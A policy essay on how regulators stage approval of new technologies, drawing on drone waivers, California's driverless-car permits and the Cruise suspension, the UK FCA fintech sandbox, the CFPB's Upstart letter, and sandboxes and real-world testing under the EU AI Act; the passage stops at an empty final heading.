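In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule that would let operators routinely fly drones beyond their sight without applying for waivers. The Department of Transportation credits the proposal partly to data from more than 70,000 flights in BEYOND, an FAA partnership program. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) reports that flights in North Texas, where several companies deliver packages in shared airspace, also contributed. The FAA concluded from those flights that the industry could run much of a drone traffic system itself. This finding is good evidence for the waiver approach, because flying one drone at a test site could not have produced it.

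However, the FAA often failed to collect or use the evidence it needed. GAO found in 2023 that the agency tracked how quickly it processed waivers but did not analyze them to learn which precautions worked. The committee advising it on the new rule never received the final report of the pilot program that Chula Vista had joined. McNabb's *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (2025) summarizes a later audit by the inspector general, which found that operators in BEYOND had flown more than 44,000 flights beyond the pilot's sight, but fewer than 763 of them without an observer. Flights with an observer provide little evidence of whether equipment alone can prevent a collision, which the FAA has to know before it stops requiring an observer. Even the count of 763 is uncertain. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme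 goals and data*, one operator told the auditors that it had flown without observers on flights that the FAA had recorded as having them.

Faster waivers may also produce less evidence. Chula Vista had to submit flight data every month, while agencies with the 2025 waiver must report incidents but do not have to send the FAA regular reports.

The most disputed part of Part 108 would give drones the right of way, in some circumstances, over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. Most waivers have relied on receiving broadcasts, so past flights are weaker evidence that drones can avoid aircraft that don't send them. The final rule has been under White House review since July 10, 2026, and the FAA missed its legal deadline of December 7 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses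 Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until a final rule takes effect, operators need waivers or exemptions.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California permits driverless cars in stages, through two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car can use public roads without a driver. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers for hire, decides whether the company can offer rides and charge for them. A company needs the DMV's permission for a stage before it can get the CPUC's.

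| Stage | What the DMV requires | What the CPUC can then allow |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained driver ready to take over, and $5 million in insurance or an equivalent | Free rides |
| Testing an empty car | Certification that the car can drive itself, a link to remote staff, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters | Free rides with no driver |
| Deployment | Test results, a data recorder, and a car that cannot drive itself outside its approved conditions | Paid rides, once the company has a passenger safety plan |

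The approved conditions are the roads, speeds, hours and weather in which the company says its car can drive safely. They work as exposure caps, and the company can apply to widen them.

The DMV's 2018 framework set no minimum number of test miles and relied heavily on companies to certify that their own cars were safe. It also required companies to report each year how often their cars' self-driving systems disengaged during tests. This rate is a poor measure of safety because a company can improve it by testing on easy streets, and a cautious safety driver who takes over early makes a good system look worse.

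Testing with a safety driver has the same limitation as flying a drone with an observer. The driver prevents the crashes that would show how dangerous the car is without one. Engineers can simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, but the simulation's accuracy depends on its assumptions about how everyone else on the road would have behaved.

### Cruise

Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors controlled, went from permission to test driverless cars to permission to run a round-the-clock taxi service across the city in less than three years. In October 2020 the DMV let it test five cars with nobody at the wheel. The CPUC allowed free rides in June 2021. A year later it let Cruise charge for rides in up to 30 cars, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour. On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and its rival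 Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, with no cap on the number of cars.

City officials had opposed the expansion. The fire department had recorded 55 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work, and the city wanted the commission to expand service gradually as the companies met performance targets. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, thought the technology could make roads safer and voted for the expansion, though he acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Approving the expansion on that basis may have been a reasonable risk, but affirmative safety would have required the companies to supply the comparison first.

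On August 17 a fire truck on an emergency call collided with a Cruise car carrying a passenger. The next day, although the CPUC had removed the cap only eight days earlier, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. Cruise agreed.

On October 2 a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

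Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned of the dragging only later, from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video, possibly over a faulty connection, but had not told officials about the dragging.

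The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, on October 24, 2023. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC suspended its own permit the same day. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so it was back at the first stage. The company never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

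The earlier stages were very unlikely to reveal this flaw. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a crash of this kind with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the 30 cars it had in 2022 had each driven 100 miles a night, they would have covered about 1.1 million miles a year. Even at the higher rate, such a crash would have happened about once every nine years, on average.

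For a fault this rare, the caps mainly reduced how many people were exposed to it, and the DMV's power to act quickly mattered more. Like the NRC at Diablo Canyon, it could suspend first and hold a hearing afterwards. Cruise also operated every car itself, so it could take them all off the road at once. The weak point was that the DMV depended on Cruise to explain what its car had done, and it acted only after it had seen the rest of the video.

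### Changes to California's rules

The Cruise case also showed that the DMV lacked good options between full permission and suspension. When it wanted Cruise to run a smaller fleet in August 2023, it asked the company to cut it. In April 2025 the DMV proposed regulations, which it revised that December, that would let it restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather without suspending the permit. Companies would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe. They would also report stalled cars and hard braking instead of disengagement figures.

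The proposal would require a company to test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles at each stage before moving to the next. This requirement would keep out companies with almost no experience, but meeting it would be weak evidence of safety, so approval would have to depend mostly on the safety case. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have roughly four injury crashes per million miles, so a car as dangerous as the average driver would have about an 80% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one.

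Traffic enforcement also had a gap, because California police normally ticket the driver and a driverless car has none. Starting in July 2026, a 2024 state law lets police send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. The notice gives the DMV a record of violations that did not cause a crash.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, received the same permission as Cruise in August 2023 and has since expanded well beyond San Francisco. Its record is the best evidence so far on whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers.

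*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers trips without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven cars in the same areas, excluding freeways and adjusting for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but there were so few that the true reduction could be from about 40% to 99%. Waymo's later figures, through June 2025, cover 96 million miles and show 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes of any kind.

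The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplies the mileage. The crash reports are public because federal regulators require companies to file them, so outsiders can check that half of the calculation. The human comparison group includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. That is the right comparison for estimating what happens when a Waymo replaces an average trip, but it doesn't show that the system drives better than a sober person in a new car.

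Insurance claims help with part of this problem. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims, and 90% fewer when the comparison included only recent car models with modern safety features. Claims also depend on who was at fault, whereas crash counts include crashes where another driver hit a stopped Waymo.

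The evidence about deaths is much weaker. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death, by the same arithmetic that gave 30,000 reactor-years for core damage. This figure is rough, because city streets may have a different death rate from roads in general. The results also pool several versions of Waymo's software, and a regulator can't use them to judge another company's cars.

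Crash rates can also miss dangerous behavior that has not yet hurt anyone. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some of them after the company had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall that December to correct the software. Children step out from behind buses rarely enough that cars can drive millions of miles before such a fault causes an injury.

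Some failures appear only in a large fleet. On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to remote staff for confirmation first. The requests piled up, and cars stood in intersections and blocked traffic until Waymo paused the service. With 30 cars, the staff could probably have answered every request, so a small trial would not have revealed the problem.

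## Sandboxes for financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Firms use it to try new products on a small number of real customers, much as California's driverless taxis began with small fleets. The FCA says more than 95 other regulators have copied the idea.

### From application to exit

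The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* require an applicant to show that its product is meant for the UK financial market, is genuinely innovative, would benefit consumers and is ready to test. The applicant must also need the sandbox, for example because its product doesn't fit the existing rules or because full authorization would cost too much for a short test. The FCA excludes tests that involve taking deposits, underwriting insurance or running certain trading venues, because these services are complex and heavily regulated.

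The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes the current process. Staff screen an application within two to three weeks. A panel of senior officials then reviews it, usually within 8 to 12 weeks, and a rejected firm cannot appeal.

Most start-ups then need authorization, because UK law requires it for regulated activities such as giving investment advice. The FCA grants a restricted version that covers only the agreed test, often with limits on the number or type of customers. The firm must still meet the Threshold Conditions, the minimum standards for every authorized firm, but the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) explains that officials assess the firm in proportion to what it will do in the test.

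A case officer oversees the testing, which usually lasts about six months. The firm then has three months to submit a final report, and it must apply to have the restrictions lifted if it wants to continue on a larger scale. Without that application, it has permission only for the test, so it gains little by stalling, unlike a drug company that can keep selling a drug under an accelerated approval.

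In *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), its original design, the FCA considered borrowing a rule from clinical trials, under which customers would give informed consent after learning of the risks and the compensation available. It decided instead to agree on safeguards case by case. Officials now count it against applicants if they cannot provide appropriate redress.

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes safeguards for customers from the first year. Every firm needed a plan for ending its test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Many firms sending money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. A firm that promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend 95% of its value interest-free had to hold extra capital in case it couldn't find buyers. In most tests of automated financial advice,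 a qualified adviser checked the software's recommendations. One firm sent customers their reports immediately but told them not to act until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

A test in which an adviser checks the software can show how often the adviser had to correct it. This is more direct evidence than a count of a self-driving car's uneventful trips. But like a road test with a safety driver, it doesn't show what would happen without the adviser.

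### Which rules the FCA can relax

The FCA tells applicants that the sandbox is "not a regulatory exempt space." It can waive or modify its own rules for a test, but only if complying would be unduly burdensome or would defeat the rules' purpose, and if the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. It cannot waive national or international law. When the FCA designed the sandbox, it had no power to waive many requirements set by EU law or the separate regulations that govern payment firms.

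If neither guidance nor a waiver fits, the FCA can promise in a letter not to take enforcement action over the test, as long as the firm keeps to the agreed conditions. The FCA can still close the test, and the letter does not limit the firm's liability to its customers.

In the first year, the FCA used restricted authorization more than any other tool. The sandbox therefore relied mostly on keeping tests small and supervising them closely, and it gave firms few exemptions from the rules.

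### How many firms get through

The FCA accepted 24 of the 69 firms that applied in the first round, and 172 of 629 by the end of 2023. In the year to March 2026 it accepted 14 of 142, according to figures that the FCA (2026) released under freedom of information law, although some applications may have been pending. *Theme 4*, an FCA page of performance data, shows that the FCA most often refused firms because they did not need the support or were not innovative enough, so a refusal is weak evidence that a product is dangerous.

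Many accepted firms never run a test. By the end of 2023, only 44% of accepted firms in wholesale finance had run one, and only 25% of those turning investment funds into digital tokens had. In the first round, 75% of accepted firms completed testing, and about 90% of those continued toward a wider launch. The FCA reported in 2017 that most firms with a restricted authorization had gone on to get a full one, but it didn't give the number.

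The FCA reported that it authorized insurance intermediaries and payment firms from the sandbox in about 60% of the usual time. That figure excludes the weeks of help the firms received before applying.

About two years after the first round, 76% of the firms that had tested were still active in the UK, compared with 57% of those the FCA had turned away. The groups were so small that chance alone could plausibly produce that gap. So could selection, if the FCA tended to accept stronger firms. For example, half the applicants might be strong firms with a 90% chance of surviving and half weak firms with a 40% chance, with or without the sandbox. If the FCA accepted 50% of the strong firms and 20% of the weak ones, 76% of the accepted firms would survive, compared with 59% of the rejected ones. The FCA acknowledged that it could not know how firms would have done without its support.

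### Whether the sandbox helps firms raise money

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, dealt with selection by comparing sandbox firms with each other. They studied 56 small firms that entered in five rounds between 2016 and 2019. At any moment some firms had entered and others were still to come, so the later entrants could serve as a comparison group. In simplified form, their model is

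yᵢₜ = βSᵢₜ + fᵢ + qₜ + eᵢₜ.

Here yᵢₜ is the money that firm i raises in quarter t, Sᵢₜ is 1 once the firm has entered the sandbox and 0 before, and β is the effect of entry. The term fᵢ accounts for everything about the firm that stays the same, including its underlying quality, and qₜ accounts for market conditions that affect every firm. The error term eᵢₜ is what remains unexplained.

A firm's chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points after it entered the sandbox, an increase of about half over the average of 6.1%. Cornelli and colleagues also report that firms raised about 15% more capital, or $700,000, but this estimate is less reliable. Firms raise nothing in most quarters, so the study used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With so many zeros, the estimated percentage depends on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars.

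The model cannot correct for selection that changes over time. For example, a firm that applies just as its product becomes ready for investors would have raised more money anyway. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that firms were already raising more before they entered, and entry dates were mostly unrelated to a firm's age, location or revenue. The increase was also larger for younger firms and for money from foreign or first-time investors, who usually know least about a firm. These checks make it more likely that the effect is real, but they caution that entry is not random.

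They also found that about 75% of sandbox firms survived, compared with 60% of similar firms outside. That comparison is weaker because it matches firms on characteristics such as age and industry but cannot match them on quality that only the FCA could see.

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) suggests instead that the FCA mostly picks firms that were already doing better. The researchers paired each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same industry and year, then measured separately how sandbox firms differed from their pairs and how they changed after entry. Sandbox firms had more employees and were more likely to raise money, but neither measure rose significantly after they entered. The result was the same when the researchers compared only firms that entered at different times, as Cornelli and colleagues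 had done.

However, the sample had only 38 sandbox firms with fundraising data. The results are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 8 percentage points in the chance of raising money to a rise of about 6. That range includes the 3-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found. But firms in this sample raised money more often to begin with, so a 50% increase in their chance would be a larger rise in percentage points, and the results probably exclude it. The two studies also controlled for firms' characteristics differently. The sandbox may well give some firms a modest boost, but the evidence for a large one is weak.

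Hellmann and colleagues found signs that the sandbox also benefits firms outside it. When a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. One possible reason is that rivals can copy whatever the FCA has accepted. For example, a crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves by passing short online quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. But the FCA may also favor applicants from industries that are about to grow, which could produce the same pattern. The study checked for this by looking at the quarters before entry, but that works only if the coming growth was already visible. It also tested several quarters for each outcome, so some of the significant results could be due to chance.

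### Nobody measured harm to customers

These studies measure funding, company size, patents, new entrants and survival, but not customers' financial losses, complaints or refunds. Cornelli and colleagues considered it too early to judge the effect on consumers. A firm can survive and attract investors by overcharging its customers, so the measured outcomes are poor surrogates for safety.

The FCA reported that in one trial, HSBC customers who used an app with automatic savings rules saved about 20% more than similar customers who did not. It also reported that every test in the sandbox's first year kept to its standard safeguards, which shows that firms followed the rules but not how customers fared. Researchers could compare complaints and losses per customer at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox, ideally over several years, because the harm from bad investment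 advice can take that long to appear.

### The objections

Some critics think a regulator should not promote the firms it supervises. Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, rejected a proposal for US sandboxes in 2018, saying "Toddlers play in sandboxes. Adults play by the rules." The FCA can reply that its sandbox exempts firms from very little and that the law requires it to promote competition in consumers' interests. It also turns most applicants away. Still, the agency has an interest in the program looking successful. Its 2026 report *Innovation Insights* lists supporting growth among the agency's priorities and describes plans for more work with the government on UK competitiveness. Its tenth-anniversary report repeats the finding that sandbox firms are 50% more likely to raise funding but omits the researchers' caveat about selection.

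Acceptance can also look like a seal of approval. Deloitte (2018) found that market credibility was one of firms' main reasons for applying, and firms it interviewed said acceptance had made them more credible to investors and customers. The timing of the funding supports this. Cornelli and colleagues found that funding increased most in the first two to four quarters after entry, so some of the increase probably came before a six-month test could have shown much. Investors may have been responding to close supervision or lower legal costs, but the researchers could not rule out that investors saw acceptance as a stamp of approval.

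The FCA tells applicants that it cannot endorse their proposals and discourages applications from firms that want an endorsement, but customers don't read the application guide. The FCA also publishes the names of firms in the sandbox, which helps transparency but gives the firms something to advertise. A clear notice to each customer that the product is on trial, and that the FCA has not found it safe, would more directly address the risk that customers may mistake a place in the sandbox for an endorsement.

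Others have argued that the tests are too small. Future Nexus' *The UK's FCA Regulatory Sandbox Shows Mixed Results* (2017) reports that in 2017 the Financial Times blog FT Alphaville considered some tests of distributed ledgers, the technology behind digital currencies, too limited to show whether the technology would work. Small tests reveal even less about risks to the financial system. If an automated adviser tells 500 customers to sell the same fund on the same day, the sales will have little effect. With 500,000 customers, the sales could push down the price and lead the software to recommend more selling.

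The FCA continues to supervise authorized firms after the six-month test, which it never intended to settle such questions. A better answer is to raise the limits in steps, as the Bank of England and the FCA do in a separate Digital Securities Sandbox for the systems that record and settle trades. Latham & Watkins' *FCA Regulatory Sandboxes* reports that HSBC became the first firm to pass that sandbox's second gate on July 13, 2026, which let it offer live services within set limits.

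### The Upstart letter

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau developed a policy much like the FCA's no-enforcement letters. It issued its first "no-action letter" in September 2017 to Upstart, an online lending company that uses machine learning to approve and price loans. Besides credit history, Upstart's model considered applicants' education and employment. Such information can help people with short credit histories, but it can also disadvantage a racial group indirectly, for example through the colleges its members tend to attend.

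The bureau's staff wrote that they had no present intention of recommending action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. The letter lasted three years, and the bureau could withdraw it at any time. In return, Upstart had to report on its lending and compare its model with a conventional one. This reporting gave the bureau more information about the risk, but the letter did not limit the risk because it did not cap the number of borrowers.

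In August 2019 the bureau published the results. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the conventional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average. The bureau reported no disparities by race, sex or age that called for further analysis under the plan. But Upstart had run the comparisons itself, and the conventional model was a simulation.

In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, sent Upstart loan applications that differed only in the applicant's college. It found that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method but agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax review its lending. In 2021 the firm reported that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white ones. This finding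 is consistent with the bureau's results, because a model can treat groups unequally and still be no worse than the conventional alternative. A lower approval rate alone also does not prove illegal discrimination, since the lender may be able to justify it by differences in default risk.

The bureau gave Upstart a second three-year letter in November 2020. In spring 2022, Upstart told the bureau it wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model, and the bureau needed time to review them. Upstart asked to end the letter so it could make the changes without waiting, and the bureau terminated it that June. Because Upstart had never needed the letter to lend, it could leave the program and keep its product on the market. A restricted authorization from the FCA gives the regulator more control, since a firm that gives it up loses its permission to operate.

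The bureau had already concluded in May 2022 that its no-action letters and a related sandbox were ineffective. It also complained that some participants had publicly claimed benefits that it had expressly not given them. It ended both policies that September.

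## Sandboxes and real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to provide a regulatory sandbox for AI. It also lets developers test high-risk AI systems on real people outside a sandbox. The developer writes the plan for these tests itself instead of agreeing on it with an authority, and in some countries testing can start if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days.

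High-risk systems include those listed in Annex III of the Act, such as AI for hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling one, the developer must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets them. For most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, the developer does this assessment itself.

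The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The testing rules have applied since August 2026. For now, a developer can sell a hiring tool without a conformity assessment but needs an approved plan to run a formal test of it. Most systems put on the market before the duties start will stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Developers therefore have little reason to use the testing rules before late 2027.

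### From the sandbox plan to the exit report

On November 10, 2026, the European Commission adopted common rules for the sandboxes in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page from a Norwegian database of EU law, reproduces the reasoning behind them. When choosing participants, authorities consider how novel the system is, whether it raises unclear legal questions, what regulators could learn from it and whether it serves the public interest. Small firms usually take part for free, and authorities may charge others what the service costs. Rejected applicants can appeal, which the FCA does not allow.

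The developer and the authority then agree on a plan with safeguards. If the project includes testing in real conditions, this plan now includes the testing plan, which used to be a separate document. The authority helps the developer find risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether the developer's precautions work. When a project uses personal data, the data protection authority must help supervise it. If a significant risk has no effective remedy, the authority can suspend the test or end the developer's participation.

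At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the developer did and the results. The developer can use the report as evidence of compliance, and whoever assesses the system later must take it "positively into account." But the Commission explicitly states in its reasoning that leaving a sandbox is not an approval to sell the system. Leaving a sandbox also gives no presumption of conformity, under which authorities assume that a system complies unless someone shows otherwise. Developers can get that presumption by following official technical standards.

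The exit report becomes public only if both the developer and the authority agree. A developer whose system performed badly has a reason to refuse, so the published reports will probably be more favourable than the full set. Each authority must publish an annual report, or a summary of one, that covers incidents and lessons learned. These reports help other regulators but may not identify the systems involved.

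### What a sandbox waives

A sandbox under the Act protects participants from fines but leaves almost all the substantive rules in place. Most of the terms below come from the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

| Rule | Position of a developer in a sandbox |
|---|---|
| Fines under the AI Act | Waived if it follows the plan, the terms and the authority's guidance in good faith |
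| Fines under other laws, such as data protection | Waived if the authority for that law actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance |
| Liability for damage to other people | Not waived |
| High-risk requirements and conformity assessment | Not waived, so the developer must comply before selling the system |
| Orders to fix or stop a test | Not waived |
| Limits on reusing personal data | Relaxed for some public-interest systems |
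| Conditions for real-world tests | The authority may lift two of them |

An authority may lift two conditions, the six-month limit on a test and the specific duty to protect subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the 2026 amendments kept this power. Lifting the time limit makes sense because the effects of some systems take longer to appear. Lifting the duty to vulnerable people is harder to justify, although the authority must still agree on safeguards for everyone's health, safety and rights.

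The exception for personal data, in Article 59, lets a developer reuse data lawfully collected for another purpose. It covers only systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health, energy, transport safety and public services, so a company building a hiring tool for private employers would not qualify. The data must be necessary to meet the Act's requirements, and the developer must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. The processing also must not lead to decisions affecting the people whose data is used, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) describes as particularly challenging. A hospital could therefore use old scans to train a diagnostic system but could not use the results to call those patients in for treatment.

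Continuing liability matters because the waiver of fines does not deal with compensation for victims. If a system in a sandbox wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, that person can sue the developer, even if the developer followed the authority's advice exactly. The person suing still has to prove their case under ordinary liability law, which can be difficult when a complex AI system caused the harm.

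### One working sandbox

The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by August 2, 2026. Countries may share a sandbox or join an existing one instead of setting up their own. In May 2026, lawmakers agreed to postpone the deadline by a year. At that point only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

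Spain had the working sandbox, which opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. Marcelin reports that the experience enabled the Spanish AI authority, AESIA, to publish compliance guidelines that December. Developers who never entered the sandbox can benefit from the guidelines too. But the pilot ran before the high-risk duties applied, and the guidelines don't measure whether the 12 systems became safer or whether anyone was harmed. So far, Spain's experience is evidence that a sandbox can help a regulator explain the law, but not that it can identify dangerous systems.

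The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees AI, open a sandbox for the whole EU. It would admit systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission would keep its separate powers over the models themselves.

Sandboxes may soon spread to other fields. On September 9, 2026, the Commission proposed a Council recommendation on common principles for them, according to Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026). The recommendation would not be binding, and it would leave the AI Act's own rules unchanged because it covers areas where EU law does not yet provide for sandboxes.

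### Legal flexibility or only advice

Critics doubt that sandboxes offer developers enough to be worth joining. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies several reasons to stay away: developers may worry about confidentiality, the authority cannot relax legal rules for them, and they leave without a presumption of conformity. A company that follows the official standards would get that presumption without showing a regulator its unfinished product.

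However, authorities must use whatever discretion the law gives them to support innovation. Protection from fines is also valuable to a company unsure how a new rule applies to it. The official standards are late, which was one of the lawmakers' reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Until the standards are published, advice from the authority that will later enforce the law may be the best guidance available.

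Participants get advice and protection from fines, but little relief from the rules. That makes the sandbox less attractive to developers but fits affirmative safety fairly well, because a system that leaves the sandbox still has to meet every requirement. The sandbox would weaken that duty mainly if assessors treated a favorable exit report as proof of compliance. Assessors, who for a hiring tool are the developers themselves, are supposed to use the report to speed up their work, and under time pressure they could easily rely on it too much.

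Differences between countries increase this risk. Ahern warns of "sandbox arbitrage," in which developers pick the least demanding authority. The November 2026 rules are meant to prevent this with common selection criteria and templates. They are also meant to get countries to recognize each other's results, which is convenient for developers but would give a lenient authority's exit report influence across the EU.

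### Testing a hiring tool outside a sandbox

Suppose that in January 2028, after the high-risk duties have started, a developer wants to try a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer is willing to use the tool, but the developer has not completed the conformity assessment. Article 60 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* reproduces as amended, lets the developer test the tool before completing the assessment.

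The developer first writes a plan that covers the test's purpose, methods, place, participants, length and monitoring. It also signs an agreement with the employer on who is responsible for what. It submits the plan on January 10 to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority neither approves nor refuses the plan within 30 days, the Act treats it as approved. Where national law does not allow tacit approval, the developer has to wait for a decision.

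Before starting, the developer registers the test in an EU database and receives an identification number. *Annex IX* (compliance-ai-h.pages.dev) lists the details the developer must supply and keep up to date, including the names of those involved and a summary of the plan. Only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the developer agrees to make it public. Tests for policing, migration and border control go into a secure section of the database, and tests on critical infrastructure are registered at national level.

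The employer then asks applicants for their consent. Under the consent provision, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 61*, each applicant must be told what the test is for, how long they will take part, and how to have the tool's output reversed or disregarded. They can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason, and neither choice may disadvantage them. An applicant who leaves can also have their personal data deleted. The employer or developer must date and document the consent and give the applicant a copy.

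The test can start in February and run for up to six months. The developer can extend it by another six months without a new approval, by notifying the authority beforehand and explaining why it needs the time. In a country with tacit approval, the test could run until February 2029 without any official having decided to allow it.

During the test, qualified people from both companies must oversee the tool, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard its recommendations. The developer must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For the hiring tool, the most likely serious incident is unlawful discrimination. The developer usually has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but less time for the most serious kinds. It must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test until the problem is fixed.

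The authority can inspect the test without warning. After a serious incident, or if it has grounds to think the developer is breaking the conditions, it can order changes, suspend the test or end it. It has to give reasons and explain how the developer can challenge the decision. When the test ends, the developer reports the outcome to the authority. Even after a successful test, the developer has to complete the conformity assessment before selling the tool.

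### How much the test could show

A test of this kind could easily miss discrimination. Suppose the tool recommends 20% of men for interview but only 16% of equally qualified women. With 500 men and 500 women in the test, the difference would be statistically significant only about 38% of the time. To detect the difference 80% of the time, the developer would need about 2,900 applicants. The developer has to report discrimination that it identifies, so discrimination that a small test misses may go unreported.

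Requiring consent further weakens the evidence, because applicants with disabilities or unusual careers may be more likely to refuse if they expect the software to treat them badly. If so, the developer will have the least evidence about the applicants the tool is most likely to harm.

Reversing a recommendation is also difficult. If the employer rejects one applicant on the tool's advice and hires another, it can reconsider the first only by creating a second job or dismissing the person it hired. In the safest design, recruiters decide without seeing the tool's rankings, and the developer compares the rankings with their decisions afterwards, so nobody loses a job because of the tool. But this design doesn't show whether recruiters would follow bad recommendations, which matters a great deal once the tool is on sale. Tests of driverless cars with safety drivers have a similar gap.

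### Consent and people outside the test

The EU requires consent for these tests because they can affect people without the closer supervision of a sandbox, as the European Commission's *Recital 141* explains. Consent protects only the test's "subjects," whom the Act defines as people who participate. For example, nine of ten applicants for a job might agree to a test of a recruitment tool while the tenth refuses. The recruiters assess her in the usual way, but if the tool overrates one of the other nine and that person gets the job, she has lost it partly because of a test she refused. Article 61 gives her no right to have the ranking disregarded, and she cannot look up the test in the database unless the developer has made the entry public.

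Consent may also not be freely given. An applicant who needs the job may agree because they suspect refusing would look uncooperative. The employer is not allowed to penalize a refusal, but an applicant would find it very hard to prove that it had. European data protection authorities have long doubted that people can consent freely to an employer's request, for much the same reason.

The police can test a high-risk AI system on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*. The test and its outcome must then have no negative effect on the subjects, and the police must delete the subjects' data afterwards. In principle, ruling out harm protects people better than asking them to accept it. But people who don't know about a test cannot complain that it harmed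 them, so the protection depends almost entirely on the police.

Supporters can reply that consent was not meant to protect bystanders, who can still sue for damages and rely on discrimination law. They can add that the authority can require a plan that limits effects on bystanders, for example by withholding the tool's rankings from recruiters until they have filled the job. This second argument depends on an official reading the plan, so it is weak when the plan takes effect because the authority did not reply.

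### Vehicles, aircraft and machinery

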